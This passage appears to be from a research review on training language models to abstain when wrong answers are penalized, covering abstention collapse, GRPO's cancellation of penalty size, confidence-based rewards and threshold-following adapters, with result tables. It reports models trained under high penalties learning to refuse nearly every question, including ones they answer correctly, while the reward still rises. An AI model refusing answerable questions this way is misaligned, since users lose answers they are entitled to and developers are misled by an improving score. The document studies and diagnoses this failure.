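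### Why training can end in constant abstention

High penalties can make a model stop answering altogether. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of L = 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle. At L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell back to 10%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how this happens. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question and p the probability that its answer is right. Training adjusts an internal quantity v, where a = σ(v) and σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning usually also includes an anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let v₀ be the original value of v and β the strength of the anchor. The push on v for that question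 is then

a(1 − a) × [p(1 + L) − L − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the expected score from answering. When p exceeds the threshold, it is positive and pushes the model to answer. The last part pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The factor outside the bracket multiplies both parts, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that almost never answers therefore learns almost nothing from the questions it could get right, and the pull towards its original behaviour is also very weak.

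A model uses the same parameters for all questions, so when most answers lose points, the pressure to abstain on hard questions also lowers a on easy ones. If each question had its own v, only questions below the threshold would drift towards abstention, which would do little harm. Che and colleagues prove that sharing parameters can drive a simplified model towards answering nothing if answering everything would lose points on average.

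The collapse is easy to miss because the reward improves throughout. In the 100-question example, a developer would see the score rise from −60 to 0 as the model became useless. Answering a well-chosen 50 of the questions would have scored +30.

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions in which answering every question lost points overall. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

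In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the reward signal from hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B also stopped answering within ten steps and gave no answers for about 6,000 more, but then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. Both models come from one family. The team also restricted the first word of each reply to a choice between answering and refusing, so it is unknown whether models that word their own refusals collapse in the same way.

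The theory fits the results of Mohamadi and colleagues. On the mathematics problems, the model trained without a penalty was right 88% of the time, so answering every problem would still have gained points at L = 1, 2 and 5. It would have lost points only at L = 10, where training was least stable.

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO, a common training method, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one of 16 replies gives an answer and the other 15 abstain. The answer then counts as +3.9 if right and −3.9 if wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. As a result, the model learns a threshold of 0.5 instead of the intended threshold.

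The same cancellation occurs whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong answers with no abstentions. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO and put t in the prompt, so this could be another reason their model ignored t. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

### Training confidence and leaving the threshold outside

Collapse can't occur if the model has to answer every question during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore had the model give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and let software abstain when c was below t. To derive the reward, they asked what the model would earn on average if t could be anything from 0 to 1. For each t they used a scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leads to the same answering rule. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward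 is

2c − c² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected reward is 2cp − c², which is highest at c = p. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 0.95 gives only 0.24. Training therefore rewards honest reporting. It also rewards being right more often, because the highest possible expected reward is p².

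The team also tried using the output of a critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods already train to predict the reward. When right answers are rewarded, this output works as an estimate of p.

The table compares these methods on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained only on mathematics, so SimpleQA tests whether the training transfers to other kinds of questions. The scores were calculated from the published figures, using a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Software withheld answers below 50% confidence.

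| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Score | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | −0.37 | 6% | 0.56 | −0.80 |
| With the confidence reward | 40% | 0.90 | +0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| With the critic's prediction | 39% | 0.88 | +0.18 | 3% | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| GPT-5, untrained for this | 68% | 0.71 | +0.40 | 44% | 0.84 | +0.17 |

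On mathematics, the small model lost points overall before the training and gained them afterward. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did, but GPT-5 still scored higher because it solved more problems.

Wu, Liu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, but the SimpleQA results only partly support this. The ranking of answers improved, but confidence remained far too high for a model that was right on 6% of questions, and the model scored well below what it would have scored by never answering. Moon's rule failed in a similar way when the questions changed from TriviaQA to PopQA. Recalibrating on some labelled SimpleQA questions might correct the confidence level, but nobody has reported that test.

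Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with a single model trained with RLCR, a method that also rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. They applied the external threshold to the RLCR model's stated confidence on the same mathematics problems.

| Penalty L | RLCR with an external threshold | Separate model for each penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| 2 | +0.69 | +0.74 |
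| 5 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| 10 | +0.17 | +0.35 |

One model with an external threshold scored better than never answering at every penalty, and nearly as well as the separate models up to L = 5. At L = 10 it did worse than they did because many of its right answers had a stated confidence below the threshold of 0.91, and it abstained on 55% of problems. This is a reasonable trade-off for covering all thresholds with one model, unless errors are heavily penalized.

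Che and colleagues recommend the same design, but with more weight on being right than on being calibrated. The reward above weights the two equally, and if a model is always wrong on a question and reports 0, nothing in that reward pushes it to improve. They prove that giving correctness more weight fixes this problem. When correctness counted twice as much as calibration, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy and calibration also improved. They read the confidence from the model's activations, not from its words, so these results don't show that the model can state it.

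### Training on examples of obedience

Moon tried a gentler kind of training, in which OLMo 3 7B learned from examples of correct decisions on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For prompts with t = 0.5 or 0.9, the example reply gave the answer if recalibrated P(True) exceeded t, and otherwise said "I don't know". For prompts with no rule or with t = 0, it always gave the answer. Moon trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and tested it at thresholds that weren't in the training examples.

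The trained model answered 17% of questions at t = 0.3, 31% at 0.5, and then 4%, 1% and 0% at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that followed the threshold would not answer more questions as it rose, so this model had not learned what the number means. It may have learned responses to two particular prompts and guessed at the rest. The examples for 0.9 were also very one-sided, with only 3.3% giving an answer.

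The training stopped working when the prompt's wording changed. At t = 0.75, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." raised coverage from 1% to more than 92%. When Moon stated the rule as point penalties, coverage was 32% to 42% and did not fall as the penalty grew.

A second adapter, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did much better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. No fixed confidence estimate could explain its decisions across thresholds for 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first adapter. It scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6 but not at 0.75, none of which were used in training.

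This version still failed a test that Moon had set beforehand. To pass, its decisions at each unseen threshold had to match the external rule's decisions at that threshold more closely than the rule's decisions at the neighbouring trained thresholds. They did not do so at any unseen threshold. The test is stricter than compliance requires, because a model that follows the threshold but is always slightly too cautious would fail it. This version did answer fewer questions than the external rule at thresholds of 0.5 and above.

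The second adapter is therefore encouraging evidence that a small model can learn to adjust to a number in its prompt. But it comes from one training run, with 50% more examples than the first. What it learned still depended on the exact wording, and the request for brevity also raised its coverage to 93%.

The results also vary between models. After training at only two thresholds, Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.088 at 0.75, a threshold not used in training, up from −0.054 before training. When Moon trained the models to state recalibrated confidence instead, two of three OLMo 3 runs gave nearly every answer a confidence of 29%, so a threshold could not separate those answers. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its confidence, and applying an external threshold of 0.75 to that confidence gave a score of +0.074.

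### Controlling coverage and controlling the score

The approaches differ in what they control, the labels they need and how well they survive a change of questions or wording.

| Approach | What it controls | Labels | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External threshold on recalibrated P(True) | coverage always, score only if the recalibration fits | 200 gave a positive score for one model at t = 0.75 | below zero from TriviaQA to PopQA at t = 0.75 |
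| External threshold on raw stated confidence | coverage always, score not reliably | none | below zero for all ten models on HLE |
| Comparing two answers | neither, as it has no setting for t | none | misses errors that the model repeats |
| Confidence reward with an external threshold | coverage always, score on questions like those in training | thousands of training problems | below zero from mathematics to SimpleQA at t = 0.5 |
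| Separate model for each penalty | coverage and score, at that penalty | thousands of training problems | the same trade-off appeared on a second set of medical questions |
| Training with the threshold in the prompt | coverage weakly, or well after training at four thresholds | thousands of training problems or examples | one added line undid it |

Coverage is easy to control with software but hard to control with a prompt. Even I-CALM, which improved selectivity, left coverage almost unchanged as its payoffs varied. The score is hard to control with any of these methods because it depends on how good the confidence signal is for the questions being asked.

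Recalibration with an external threshold is the natural first choice for someone who has a model and a few hundred labelled questions. It needs no training and works at any t. The P(True) version requires token probabilities, and where a commercial service doesn't provide them, stated confidence is the obvious substitute. The labelled questions should come from the people who will use the system, since labels from easier questions can make the system answer too often.

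High thresholds are also much harder to check than low ones. Moon's rule showed only 4% of answers at t = 0.9, so 200 labelled questions would yield about eight shown answers, too few to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 95%. Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 shown answers, or some 9,600 labelled questions at that coverage.
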